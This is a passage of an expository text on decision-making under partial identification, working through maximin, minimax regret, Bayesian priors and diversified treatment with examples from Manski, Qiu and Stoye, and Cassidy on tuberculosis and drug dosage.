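Ellsberg's 1961 example has two urns of red and black balls, one with equal numbers of each colour and one whose mix nobody knows. Many people would rather bet on the urn with the known mix, whether the bet is on red or on black. No single probability of drawing red from the other urn explains both preferences, because it would have to be below one half to explain the preference when betting on red and above one half to explain it when betting on black. A planner with several surviving states may likewise have no probabilities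 to attach to them.

Manski (1999), in *Treatment Choice under Ambiguity Induced by Inferential Problems*, showed that the surviving states often disagree about which treatment is better. Suppose a planner knows who received which treatment and how they fared, and assumes nothing else. As with the Utah records, the interval for the difference between two success rates is at least one unit wide and lies between −1 and 1, so it always includes zero. Such records settle the choice only if everyone on one treatment failed and everyone on the other succeeded. Manski adds that the planner can still choose a treatment without claiming that it is the best one.

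### The three criteria in the treatment example

Suppose the planner must give everyone the same treatment. (Some of the answers change if the planner can divide the population between treatments.) With no assumptions about the unseen outcomes, A's success rate across the population could be anywhere from 30% to 70% and B's anywhere from 28% to 88%, in any combination. The table gives the scores under each criterion, with two different priors (probabilities the planner assigns before seeing the data) for expected welfare.

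| Criterion | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (lowest success rate) | 0.30 | 0.28 | A |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 0.58 | 0.42 | B |
| Expected welfare, flat priors | 0.50 | 0.58 | B |
| Expected welfare, B went to milder cases | 0.66 | 0.46 | A |

Each treatment's success rate is lowest if everyone who received the other treatment would have failed on it. The lowest possible rates are therefore the shares of the study population who received each treatment and succeeded, 30% for A and 28% for B. A maximin planner who makes no assumptions compares these shares and chooses A, but the shares depend on how many people received each treatment. If the doctors had given A to 58% of the patients instead of 60%, with the same success rate on each treatment, the shares would have been 29% and 29.4%, and the planner would have chosen B.

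Suppose the value of treatment A lies between 0.30 and 0.70, the value of B lies between 0.28 and 0.88, and all pairs of values in these intervals are possible. The regret of choosing A is largest when A has its lowest value and B its highest, which gives 0.88 − 0.30 = 0.58. The regret of choosing B is at most 0.70 − 0.28 = 0.42, so the minimax-regret planner chooses B. A's maximum regret is larger because 0.88 + 0.28 is larger than 0.70 + 0.30, which means that B's interval has the higher midpoint. In general, when all pairs of values are possible, the planner chooses the treatment whose interval has the higher midpoint.

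Under flat priors, every value of the unseen rates a₂ and b₁ is equally likely, so the planner expects each to be one half. The expected outcomes are then 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.50 for A and 0.28 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.58 for B. These are the midpoints of the intervals, which is why minimax regret and flat priors lead to the same choice here.

The last row describes a planner who has talked to the doctors and suspects that they gave B to the milder cases. This planner expects that A would have succeeded for 90% of the people who received B, and B for only 30% of the people who received A. On these expectations, A is 20 points better than B in both groups, and the expected success rates are 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.66 for A and 0.28 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.46 for B. Only the planner's expected values for the two unseen rates matter, because each treatment's welfare is linear in its unseen rate. With the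 90% unchanged, B would be the better choice only if the 30% rose above 63%.

Even a moderate assumption can lead maximin and minimax regret to the same choice. Under the comparison of clinics, the lowest success rates are 0.45 for A and 0.49 for B, and the largest regrets are 0.34 for A and 0.06 for B. A planner would choose B under either criterion, although A is better in some of the surviving states.

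Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, study a Colombian programme that subsidised college for students who scored above a threshold on an ability test and met a wealth requirement. They ask whether the government should have raised the ability threshold. For each student excluded, a higher threshold saves about 12,200 dollars but loses 59,700 dollars multiplied by the subsidy's effect on the student's chance of attending college. The data show this effect at the old threshold, but not among the higher-scoring students whom the change would exclude.

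Using the effect at the old threshold, Qiu and Stoye estimate that raising it would lose about 6,400 dollars per excluded student. If the effect can change by at most one percentage point for each point of test score, then, ignoring sampling error, the result of a 32-point increase lies between a loss of about 13,600 dollars and a gain of about 900. The sign of the result therefore differs across the surviving states. Keeping the old threshold forgoes a gain of at most about 900 dollars per student, while raising it could lose about 13,600, so keeping it is the choice under both maximin and minimax regret. A planner who assigns probabilities to the states would raise the threshold only if the expected result were a gain, which requires it to fall in the top 6% of the interval. If the effect can change by only half a percentage point per point of score, raising the threshold loses money in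 every surviving state.

### What data can do to a prior

A planner who uses expected welfare needs to know which of their beliefs the study can correct. By Bayes's rule, the probability of a state after seeing data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that the state gave to those data:

π(s | data) ∝ π(s) · Q_s(data).

If two states s and t imply the same distribution, Q_s(data) and Q_t(data) are equal for any data. Dividing one posterior probability by the other gives

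π(s | data) / π(t | data) = π(s) / π(t).

The data can change the probability the planner assigns to the distribution being Q, but not the relative probabilities of the states that imply Q.

In the earlier list of four states, s₁, s₂ and s₃ imply Q and s₄ implies Q′. Suppose the planner gives them prior probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and a small study produces data that are four times as probable under Q as under Q′. The new probabilities are 1/7, 2/7, 3/7 and 1/7. If the planner then learns from a huge study that the distribution is Q, they become 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 and 0. Before and after each study, s₂ is twice as probable as s₁, and s₃ is three times as probable as s₁.

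The data can still change beliefs about unseen outcomes, as the economists Jean-Pierre Florens and Anna Simoni stress in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*. If the planner's prior links an unseen quantity to one that the data reveal, learning the second changes beliefs about the first. For example, a planner may believe before the study that the people who receive A will be sicker, and that their success rate on B would be 10 points lower than that of the people who receive B. When the study shows that 70% of the people on B succeeded, the planner expects that 60% of the people on A would have succeeded on B. The study changes the planner's expectation for b₁ only through the assumed 10-point gap. It cannot show whether that gap is right, because it records no outcomes on B for the people who received A.

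Planners often use a prior without noticing. Manski describes researchers who pick one plausible or convenient state and choose the best action for it, as if they knew it was true. He calls this an imputation rule and notes that it is in effect a prior that gives that state a probability of 1.

### Is this a difficulty for a Bayesian?

The British statistician Dennis Lindley remarked in 1971 that non-identification causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach. As long as the prior is proper, meaning its probabilities add up to 1, the rule above always gives a posterior, and the planner can use it to calculate the expected welfare of every action and choose one. In 1974 Joseph Kadane added that identification is a property of the likelihood (the probabilities of the data under each state), so Bayesians face the same classes of observationally equivalent states as everyone else.

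*The Bayesian Way* (2025) contrasts Lindley's remark with a warning from the econometrician Dale Poirier, who wrote in 1998 that "there is no Bayesian free lunch." A Bayesian can analyse an unidentified model, but the data will provide no information about some quantities. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) also holds that Bayesians don't need identification to draw conclusions, but accepts that without it some uncertainty generally remains even with infinite data, unless the prior removes it.

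In the treatment example, a planner with independent flat priors who knows Q assigns a probability of 19/30, or about 63%, to B being the better treatment. Data from a million more patients would not change that probability, and a colleague with the prior about milder cases would still prefer A. Enough data of this kind will resolve a disagreement between planners about Q, but not one about the unseen outcomes.

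Proper priors, whose probabilities add up to 1, also matter more here than in an identified problem. In an identified problem, a planner can often start with an improper prior, such as one spread evenly over all positive numbers, because updating on the data soon produces a proper distribution. This fails for the earlier planner who wants to know the average cost per patient when 1% of the records are missing and costs have no ceiling. The data never change the planner's beliefs about the missing patients' costs, so a planner who started with such a prior would never have a proper distribution for those costs and could not calculate an expected cost.

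Moon and Schorfheide (2012) compared Bayesian and frequentist intervals in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*. A Bayesian credible interval contains the true value with a stated probability, according to the researcher's beliefs. A frequentist confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. The two usually agree in large samples when the quantity is point-identified. Moon and Schorfheide showed that under partial identification, Bayesian intervals leave out part of the estimated identified set, while frequentist intervals extend beyond it.

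For instance, a planner who knows Q and has a flat prior on a₂ is 90% sure that A's success rate lies between 0.32 and 0.68. Without the prior, the planner could not rule out 0.31 or 0.69. A frequentist with a sample of 10,000 people would report a range of about 0.29 to 0.71, which is wider than the true bounds to allow for sampling error at both ends. The Bayesian interval is narrower only because of the prior, though readers could mistakenly attribute this to better data.

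Lindley was right that a planner with probabilities can always reach a decision, and a planner who knows something about the patients has good reason to use that knowledge. But the prior over the surviving states then determines the choice, so the planner should defend that prior like any other assumption.

### Using many priors at once

A planner who is unwilling to choose one prior could use several. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, use a single prior for what the data can reveal and every possible prior for what the data cannot. The researcher then does not have to specify the part of the prior that data never revise, and reports the range of answers across the resulting class of posteriors.

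If the planner knows Q, this range is the identified set. One prior in the class gives probability 1 to the state in which A succeeds for 30% of the population, another gives probability 1 to the state in which A succeeds for 70%, and the rest give expected rates in between. For any action, the worst prior puts all the probability on the state that is worst for that action. Choosing the action with the highest expected welfare under its worst prior is therefore the same as maximin, and choosing the one with the smallest expected regret under its worst prior is the same as minimax regret.

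Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) object that this class of priors is huge and includes unrealistic ones, such as those that give an extreme scenario a probability of 1. Their paper *Estimation under Ambiguity* proposes that the researcher start from a prior that seems roughly right and consider only the priors close to it.

A simple version of this idea shows how firmly a prior supports a choice. Under flat priors, the planner expects both unseen rates to be 0.50, which gives B an 8-point advantage. Suppose the planner allows either expectation to be wrong by up to h. In the case least favourable to B, the planner expects a₂ = 0.50 + h and b₁ = 0.50 − h, and B's advantage falls to 0.08 − h. So B is the better choice for every prior whose expectations are within 8 points of one half. The planner who thinks the milder cases received B can be wrong by up to 20 points before A stops being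 the better choice. Choosing A depends on stronger beliefs but is less sensitive to small errors in them.

### Adding an action that nobody chooses

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff raised an objection to minimax regret that does not depend on any prior. The table gives an example with two states, in which the planner at first has only actions A and B. (These are not the treatments.)

| Action | Welfare in state 1 | Welfare in state 2 | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
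|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 7 | not available | 7 |

Without C, the best possible welfare is 8 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. Choosing A falls short of the best by 0 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, while choosing B falls short by 6 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. A therefore has the smaller maximum regret, 4 compared with 6.

When C becomes available, the best possible welfare in state 2 rises from 4 to 7. A's regret in state 2 therefore rises to 7 and B's rises to 3, while their regrets in state 1 do not change. C has a regret of 7 in state 1. B now has the smallest maximum regret, 6, so the planner switches from A to B, even though the planner does not choose C and its availability gives no information about which state is true.

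Defenders of minimax regret can reply that the criterion is meant to keep the planner close to the best available action, so the set of available actions has to matter. With C available, choosing A in state 2 means missing 7 units of welfare instead of 4. This reply is reasonable if the planner is accountable for missed opportunities, for example to a public that will later compare the result with what another policy would have achieved. It is weaker if the planner cares only about the welfare people end up with, since adding C does not change the welfare that A or B produces.

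A planner using minimax regret should list only the actions that are available. If C is a treatment that the health service could never afford, listing it would change the planner's choice from A to B for no good reason.

Neither maximin nor expected welfare has this problem. The lowest welfare is 0 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, so a maximin planner chooses B whether or not C is available. If each state has probability one half, expected welfare is 4 for A and 3 for B, so a planner who maximizes expected welfare prefers A to B whatever other actions are available.

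### Arguments for and against each criterion

In 1951, Savage criticized maximin as "ultrapessimistic", and the treatment example shows why. A maximin planner gives everyone A solely because of the state in which nobody would have succeeded on the treatment they did not receive. A is better by 2 points in that state but worse by 58 points in another surviving state, and the planner gives this no weight. Savage also objected that, with sample data, maximin can lead a planner to ignore informative evidence.

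Manski accepts that maximin makes sense in a competitive game, where an opponent sees the planner's action and then picks the worst state for the planner. Diseases and labour markets involve no such opponent. Where the state is fixed but unknown, he finds no compelling reason for or against maximin, and regards its appeal as a personal matter. Some planners think it essential to guard against the worst case. Wald, who proposed the criterion for statistical decisions, claimed only that it seemed in general to be a reasonable solution.

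Maximin has an advantage for a planner who can rank outcomes but cannot say how much better one is than another. Stretching or compressing the welfare scale changes the gaps between outcomes but preserves their ranking. Maximin depends only on the ranking, while the other two criteria depend on the gaps. If we replace each number for A and B in Chernoff's example with its square root, the largest regret becomes 2 for A and about 1.41 for B, so without C the minimax-regret planner would switch from A to B. The maximin planner chooses B on either scale.

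On the other hand, a benefit that people would receive under either action can change the maximin choice. Suppose that everyone in state 2 of the example receives 10 extra units of welfare. A now yields 8 and 10, and B yields 2 and 14. The lowest welfare is 8 for A and 2 for B, so the maximin planner switches from B to A. Regrets don't change, because the benefit raises the welfare from each action and the best attainable welfare by the same amount.

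Jörg Stoye, who compared the criteria by the axioms they satisfy, describes the same trade-off. Maximin violates the kind of consistency that the bonus tests, and minimax regret violates independence from actions that nobody chooses. Expected welfare satisfies both conditions, but the planner must supply probabilities.

Manski defends minimax regret because he thinks it desirable to stay close to the best action in every state. Minimax regret and maximin coincide only in special cases, such as when the best attainable welfare is the same number M in every state. An action's regret is then M minus its welfare, so the action with the smallest maximum regret also has the highest minimum welfare.

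Minimax regret also depends on extreme states, so it can mislead a planner who is careless about which states to include. In the treatment example, B's maximum regret of 0.42 comes from the state in which everyone who received B would have succeeded on A, and everyone who received A would have failed on B. Few planners would find this state plausible. If the planner has good grounds for removing it, or for removing the state that gives A its 0.58, the regrets have to be recalculated.

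The usual defence of subjective expected welfare is Savage's later result, from 1954, that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms behaves as if they had probabilities for the states and maximised an expected value. Bayesians add that the criterion generally avoids dominated actions. Manski replies that consistent choices need not be good ones. He quotes the Bayesian statistician James Berger, who warned that an analysis could satisfy the axioms and still be "terrible in a practical sense" if the prior was inappropriate.

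Manski goes further and questions whether to compare actions by their average outcomes. Suppose a random process did pick the state, and the planner knows its probabilities. One action gives a success rate of 0.60 with 90% probability and 0 otherwise, while another always gives 0.55. The first has the lower average, 0.54, but does better nine times out of ten. A planner who chooses only once could reasonably prefer the first, for instance by comparing medians instead of averages.

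These arguments suggest when each criterion is suitable, but none shows that one criterion is right for every planner. A planner with a credible basis for assigning probabilities to the states should use them, because maximin and minimax regret make no use of that knowledge. Among planners without such a basis, minimax regret suits those who want to limit missed gains, and maximin suits those who must keep welfare above some floor in every state.

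### Choosing before or after the distribution is known

So far the planner has learned Q and then chosen an action. Manski also considers a planner who commits to a plan c(·) before learning Q. The earlier argument that such a plan can do as well as choosing after learning Q relied on uniform point identification, but a similar result holds when several states survive.

Each state implies only one distribution, so the identified sets for different distributions do not overlap, and together they make up the whole state space. Under maximin, the score of a plan is

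min over s ∈ S of w(c(Q_s), s) = min over Q of [ min over s ∈ S(Q) of w(c(Q), s) ].

The term in brackets depends only on the action that the plan assigns to Q. The planner can therefore maximise each term without lowering the others, which gives the highest possible overall minimum. Maximising the term for a given Q is also what the planner would do after learning Q. The same argument works for minimax regret, where the planner minimises the largest regret instead of maximising the lowest welfare. For expected welfare, the score of a plan is a sum over the possible distributions, and the planner can maximise each part of the sum separately.

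So a planner who chooses the best action after learning Q has also followed a plan that was best in advance. With the four-state list, a planner using minimax regret chooses B if the study reveals Q, with a largest regret of 0.10, and A if it reveals Q′, with no regret. This plan's largest regret over all four states is 0.10, and no other plan has a smaller one.

The reverse does not always hold for maximin and minimax regret. If the plan is to give B regardless of the study's results, its regret under Q′ is also 0.10. Its largest regret over the four states is therefore no higher than that of the other plan, and minimax regret applied in advance ranks the two equally. But after learning Q′, the planner would know that A is better by 10 points. Choosing after Q is known avoids such plans. Under expected welfare, the two plans cannot tie if the planner gives s₄ some probability, because the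 loss in that state lowers the average.

A planner who uses a set of priors can prefer one action before learning Q and another afterward. Suppose that only s₁, s₂ and s₄ are possible, and that the planner consults two advisers and judges each plan by the lower of the two success rates they expect. If the study reveals Q′, the planner will give A. The advisers assign the following probabilities.

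| State | Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 | w(A, s) | w(B, s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| s₂ | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| s₄ | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Before the study, the plan of giving A after Q has an expected success rate of 0.582 according to both advisers. The plan of giving B after Q has a rate of 0.608 according to Adviser 1 and 0.528 according to Adviser 2. The planner compares the lower figure for each plan, 0.582 for A and 0.528 for B, and plans to give A. The study then reveals Q, which rules out s₄. Adviser 1 now assigns a probability of 90% to s₂, and Adviser 2 assigns 90% to s₁. The lower expected rate is now 0.42 for A and 0.52 for B, so the planner gives B.

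Adviser 1's low opinion of A had little influence before the study because that adviser thought Q unlikely, but it counted in full once the study revealed Q. Giacomini and Kitagawa's class of priors avoids this reversal when the planner learns Q exactly. All priors in the class share a single prior for Q, so they agree on the weight of each distribution, and the planner can again choose an action for each distribution separately.

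That protection disappears when the planner sees only a noisy sample. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) applies such a class to a policymaker who uses an experiment to choose between a new policy and the status quo, but worries that the effect may differ in the target population. The paper shows that the best rule chosen before seeing the sample generally disagrees with the best action chosen afterwards, whereas the two always agree under a single prior.

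The argument about separate identified sets explains why. The same state can produce many samples, so a planner choosing in advance can balance a mistake in one sample against a success in another. After the sample arrives, the planner has only that sample to consider. Each state implies only one Q, so a planner who learns Q exactly cannot balance mistakes this way.

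## Splitting or randomising between actions

In the previous section the planner had to give everyone the same treatment. Many planners can also give B to a randomly chosen share δ of the population and A to the rest. In a large population, people chosen at random respond on average as everyone would, so welfare in state s is

(1 − δ) · w(A, s) + δ · w(B, s).

Under some criteria, a split of this kind does better than either treatment alone.

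### The minimax-regret share

Three states in the four-state list, s₁, s₂ and s₃, fit Q. The losses are the same as for the randomised choice earlier: 0.10δ in s₁, where A is better, and 0.30(1 − δ) in s₂, where B is better. The loss in s₃, where B is better by 20 points, is never larger than the loss in s₂. As δ rises, the loss in s₁ grows and the loss in s₂ shrinks, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at δ = 0.75. With three quarters of the population on B, the planner loses 7.5 points in either state, whereas giving everyone B could lose 10.

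For any other set of surviving states, let M_A be the largest advantage that A has over B in any of them, and M_B the largest advantage that B has over A. If a share δ receives B, the largest regret is the larger of δ · M_A and (1 − δ) · M_B. Setting these equal gives

δ = M_B / (M_A + M_B),

and the largest regret is then M_A · M_B / (M_A + M_B). The table applies the formula to the treatment example under several of the earlier assumptions.

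| Surviving states | M_A | M_B | Share given B | Largest regret, everyone on B | Largest regret, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁, s₂ and s₃ only | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| No assumptions | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.244 |
| Cap of 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.083 |
| Similar patients at both clinics | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.051 |
| Cap of 0.2 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

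In the last row, B is at least as good as A in every surviving state, so giving anyone A has no benefit. In the other rows, splitting reduces the largest regret by a proportion equal to the share of people it moves to A, which is 42% with no assumptions and 15% with the two clinics. The reduction is at most one half, and reaches that only when M_A and M_B are equal.

Splitting protects against large losses, but it can do worse than giving everyone the same treatment. Manski distinguishes a type A error, choosing A when B is better, from a type B error, choosing B when A is better. Giving everyone the same treatment rules out one of these errors but risks making the other for the whole population. A split always makes one of them, but only for part of the population. If the truth is s₃, giving everyone B loses nothing, but a planner who made no assumptions and gave 42% of people A would lose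 8.4 points.

With no assumptions, M_A and M_B add up to 1, and the share that gets B equals the share of the study population that succeeded on B, 28%, plus the share that failed on A, 30%. The share that gets B therefore rises with B's observed success and falls with A's, a property that *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) derives for outcomes on any bounded scale.

For the Utah records, the no-assumptions interval runs from 56 percentage points less reoffending to 44 points more. By the same calculation, a minimax-regret planner would send 56% of juveniles to residential facilities, whereas the judges sent 11%. The planner's share is so large because the records don't rule out that residential treatment would have stopped nearly all the juveniles who weren't sent there from reoffending. A planner who finds that incredible should exclude such possibilities and recalculate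 the share.

### Choosing probabilities

Manski treats any decision rule as a choice of probabilities. If a rule leads the planner to take action d with probability δ(d), its expected welfare in state s is

Σ δ(d) · w(d, s),

where the sum runs over all d ∈ C. Two rules with the same probabilities are therefore equally good in every state, however they arrive at the action. A planner who refuses to randomise can only use probabilities of 0 and 1. To use any others, the planner needs nothing more than a random number, for example one between 0 and 1, with B the choice if it falls below 0.58. Fresh observations from the study would also do. Once the planner knows Q, they reveal nothing more about the state, but they are random and can serve as a lottery.

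A planner with a single prior never needs this wider choice. A mixture's expected welfare is a weighted average of A's and B's, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. Under the flat priors of the previous section, expected welfare was 0.50 for A and 0.58 for B, so a mixture gives 0.50 + 0.08δ, which is highest when δ is 1. If A and B had the same expected welfare, every mixture would be as good as either of them.

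Maximin sometimes selects a mixture of actions. In Manski's example with two states and two actions, the first action yields 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and the second action yields the reverse. Either action alone guarantees only 0. If the planner takes the second action with probability δ, expected welfare is 1 − δ in the first state and δ in the second, so δ = ½ guarantees 0.5. Mixing helps because each action does well where the other does badly. In the treatment example with no assumptions, one state is the worst for both treatments, yielding 0.30 for A and 0.28 for B. Giving B to a share δ of the population then guarantees 0.30 − 0.02δ, so the maximin planner gives everyone A. But if only s₁, s₂ and s₃ remain possible, no state is the worst for both treatments, and maximin gives each treatment to half the population. This guarantees 0.55, compared with 0.50 for B alone.

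Under minimax regret, a planner who faces ambiguity between two treatments always does best to assign some people to each. Suppose everyone is on B, so that the only regret is in states where A is better. Moving a few people to A reduces that regret. It also creates regret in states where B is better, but this starts from zero, so the largest regret falls. The same argument applies if everyone is on A. The planner should give everyone the same treatment only if it dominates the other.

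Manski (2023) notes in *Social Planning under Uncertainty*, crediting Stoye, that the result does not extend to three actions. Suppose one action yields 0.90 in one state and 0.10 in another, a second yields the reverse, and a third yields 0.60 in both. The third action has a regret of 0.30 in each state. Any mixture that includes either of the other two has a larger maximum regret, so a planner who minimises maximum regret should choose the third action for certain.

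Minimax regret does not always call for splitting when the planner has only a noisy estimate of Q, either. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), the minimax-regret rule chooses an action by the sign of the estimate as long as ambiguity is small relative to sampling precision. However, *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) shows that a planner who minimises squared regret should always split.

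### Dividing the population or drawing once for everyone

The share δ can describe either a split of the population, with 58% given B and 42% given A, or a single lottery with a 58% chance that everyone gets B and a 42% chance that everyone gets A. The formula is the same for both, but their guarantees differ.

If the planner divides a large population, the success rate will be at most 24.4 points below the best available, whichever surviving state is true. If the planner instead holds a single lottery, everyone gets A or everyone gets B. If the draw picks A and the state is the worst one for A, the loss is 58 points, more than the 42 the planner would have risked by choosing B outright. With a lottery, 24.4 points is only the average loss over possible draws (0.42 × 0.58 ≈ 0.244).

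A planner who makes many similar decisions, such as a ministry choosing for hundreds of separate districts, could hold a lottery in each one and come close to dividing the population. Randomising is a real gamble for a government that must set one tax rate for a single national market, as in Koopmans's example, or for a doctor with one patient. Manski asked, about expected welfare in general, whether it is reasonable to judge a gamble by its average, and a planner who will draw only once has some reason to think it is not.

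### Tuberculosis

In 2010 the World Health Organization endorsed Xpert, a tuberculosis test that is faster and more accurate than looking for the bacteria in sputum under a microscope, but later trials found that introducing it had no effect on illness or deaths. Cassidy and Manski (2019), in *Tuberculosis diagnosis and treatment under uncertainty*, looked for an explanation by modelling a clinician who decides whether to test a patient and whether to prescribe antibiotics, with or without a test result.

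In the model, antibiotics benefit patients who have the disease by G on average and harm those who don't by H on average. If a patient's risk of having the disease is P, the expected net benefit of prescribing is P · G − (1 − P) · H, so the clinician should prescribe if P exceeds H / (G + H). This threshold is 10% if the gain is nine times the harm. A test can change the treatment only if the patient's risk would be below the threshold after a negative result and above it after a positive one. If the risk would be above 10% even after a negative result, the clinician should prescribe without testing. If many patients are like this, a better test will make little difference to their health.

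Clinicians often do not know these risks well. Studies report how common the disease is and how accurate the tests are for broad groups of patients, while a clinician can observe much more about the individual patient. Cassidy and Manski illustrated the problem with data on patients in Cape Town.

Suppose a negative result leaves the risk somewhere between 5% and 20%, and the threshold is still 10%. The value of prescribing is (G + H) · (P − 0.10), so it ranges from −0.05(G + H) to 0.10(G + H). Under minimax regret, the share of these patients who should receive antibiotics is therefore 0.10 / (0.05 + 0.10), or two thirds. If the planner learned that the risk was at least 10%, the share would be 1.

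Cassidy and Manski apply this formula separately to four choices: whether to test, whether to prescribe without a test, whether to prescribe after a positive result and whether to prescribe after a negative one. They adopted this method, which they call piecemeal, because solving for all four together looked very complex. They also think it is realistic where different clinicians make the choices. But shares that each minimise the largest regret of one choice need not minimise the largest regret of the whole plan.

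The model also assumes that treating one patient does not affect whether others catch the disease. For tuberculosis, this leaves out an important benefit, since an infectious patient who recovers stops infecting others. Including this benefit would raise the value of treating an ill patient and so lower the threshold.

### Doses that nobody tested

Manski (2023) applied the formula to drug doses in *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage*, which *Epidemiology* published in 2025. Trials of new cancer drugs often compare patients on no drug with patients on the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose with acceptable side effects, and test nothing in between. Lower doses might be just as effective, and some mathematical models suggest that the doses in recent trials of immunotherapy for melanoma could be halved without any loss.

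Manski's illustration has three doses (none, middle and full) and measures a patient's welfare on a scale from 0 to 1. Disease lowers welfare by 0.75 and a side effect lowers it by 0.25. In the trial, 75% of patients on no drug have the disease and none has side effects, so their average welfare is 0.4375. On the full dose, 25% have the disease and two thirds have side effects, so the average is 0.6458.

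The only assumption about the middle dose is that a higher dose never makes the drug less effective and never removes a side effect. Between 25% and 75% of patients on the middle dose would then have the disease, and between none and two thirds would have side effects, so welfare would lie between 0.2708 and 0.8125. The full dose is better than no drug, so the planner rules out giving no drug. The middle dose could be better than the full dose by up to 0.167 or worse by up to 0.375.

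A public-health planner using minimax regret gives the middle dose to 0.167 / (0.167 + 0.375), or about 31%, of patients and the full dose to the other 69%, with a largest regret of about 0.115. In Manski's set-up, a clinician treating one patient cannot randomise and so gives the full dose, with a largest regret of 0.167. A maximin planner would also give everyone the full dose, because the middle dose guarantees only 0.27.

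Costs change which doses are chosen. If each step up in dose costs 0.15, the full dose becomes worse than no drug, and the planner gives about 41% of patients the middle dose and the rest no drug. If the full dose costs 0.30 and the middle dose is free, even the clinician with one patient chooses the middle dose, which no trial has tested. Manski made up the disease and side-effect rates. The results also depend on the welfare weights of 0.75 and 0.25, which a real planner would have to get from studies of patients' preferences.

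### Is it fair to treat like people differently?

People accept that investors hold several assets and firms make several products, but Manski reports that his proposal to diversify the treatment of people has been controversial. Splitting gives different treatments to people who look identical to the planner, which seems to violate the principle that equals deserve equal treatment. This may be tolerable with medicines, but with the Utah juveniles it would mean that two offenders with the same record received different sentences by lot.

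Manski replies that equal treatment has two meanings. A random split treats people equally before assignment, because everyone has the same chance of receiving each treatment, but unequally afterwards, because people receive different treatments. Giving everyone the same treatment is equal in both senses, but if the planner picks the wrong one, everyone receives it.

A planner who cares whether similar people end up with the same treatment can use a welfare function, considered by Manski, that subtracts a fixed amount K whenever they don't. This raises the largest regret of a split by K but doesn't change that of giving everyone B. In the treatment example with no assumptions, the split is still worthwhile if K is below 0.42 − 0.244, or about 18 points of success. With the two clinics it is worthwhile only if K is below 0.9 points, so even a slight dislike of unequal treatment would lead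 the planner to give everyone B. K can also include the practical costs of running two treatments side by side, such as training staff in both.

### Will the planner abide by the draw?

Suppose the planner holds one lottery for everyone, and the draw picks A. The planner has learned nothing new about the patients, so the largest regrets are still 0.58 for A and 0.42 for B. If asked to choose again between A for everyone and B for everyone, a minimax-regret planner would choose B. But a planner who always ignores a draw of A has really chosen B for certain, and so does not get the lottery's lower average regret.

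One remedy is to make the draw binding, for example by law or by having an independent body run it. That works only if the planner had good reason to care about the average over draws. Dividing the population avoids most of the difficulty. Once 58% of people have B and 42% have A, a planner who reconsiders without new evidence will still find this division the best. A doctor may still be tempted to override the assignment when their own patient has drawn the treatment the doctor thinks is worse.

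### Welfare that is not proportional to the share

The derivation assumes that moving one more person from A to B always changes welfare by the same amount. This fails for a vaccine, because each vaccinated person also protects others, and it may fail if the planner cares more about a given gain when the population is doing badly.

Manski (2009), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, showed that the case for a minimax-regret split survives many such changes. Suppose welfare is some continuous, increasing function of the success rate. Under ambiguity, the minimax-regret planner still treats some people with each of the two treatments, though the share may change. If welfare is the logarithm of the success rate, the share given B in the example with no assumptions is

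0.70 × 0.58 / (0.70 × 0.58 + 0.88 × 0.42),

or about 52% instead of 58%. With a logarithm, what counts is the proportion by which the result falls short of the best available. A given shortfall is a larger proportion of 0.70, the most that A could achieve, than of 0.88, the most that B could, so errors in favour of B weigh more heavily than before.

Curved welfare also gives a planner with a single prior a reason to divide people between treatments. In Manski's example with payoffs of 1 and 0, suppose the two states are equally likely and welfare is the square root of the population's average payoff. Giving everyone the same treatment has an expected welfare of 0.5. Giving each treatment to half the population yields an average payoff of 0.5 in both states, and so a welfare of about 0.71. A risk-averse investor holds a mixed portfolio for the same reason. Randomising between giving everyone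 A and giving everyone B would not help this planner, because everyone would still receive the same payoff, either 1 or 0.

### Learning from the split

If a new group of patients arrives every year, a split also helps the planner learn. Because chance alone decides who gets which treatment, the split is a randomised experiment, and its outcomes show how well each treatment would work if everyone received it. If everyone received B, the planner would learn B's success rate but nothing more about A's.

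Suppose that 58% of the first year's patients receive B and the rest receive A, and that some outcomes take time to appear. After a year, treatment has succeeded for 55% of the patients on B and 40% of those on A, and 20% of the outcomes in each group are still unknown. B's success rate must then lie between 55% and 75%, and A's between 40% and 60%. B could be better by as much as 35 percentage points and A by as much as 5, so the minimax-regret rule gives B to 35 / (35 + 5), or 87.5%, of the next group. If the final success rates are 70% for B and 50% for A, every later patient gets B.

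Manski calls this procedure adaptive diversification. The planner applies minimax regret afresh to each group, using what is known by then, and does not give any group worse care than its own minimax-regret share to benefit later patients. An experimenter who cared only about learning might choose other shares. The procedure requires each new group to respond to the treatments as earlier groups did, and a planner with authority over many patients. Manski suggests the National Health Service in Britain and the Military Health System in the United States. Cassidy and Manski proposed it for tuberculosis clinics in poorer countries, and in the Center for Global Development's *Managing “Deep” Uncertainty in Global Health* they add that it could produce evidence like that of a randomised trial on a much larger scale.

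## Deciding from a finite sample

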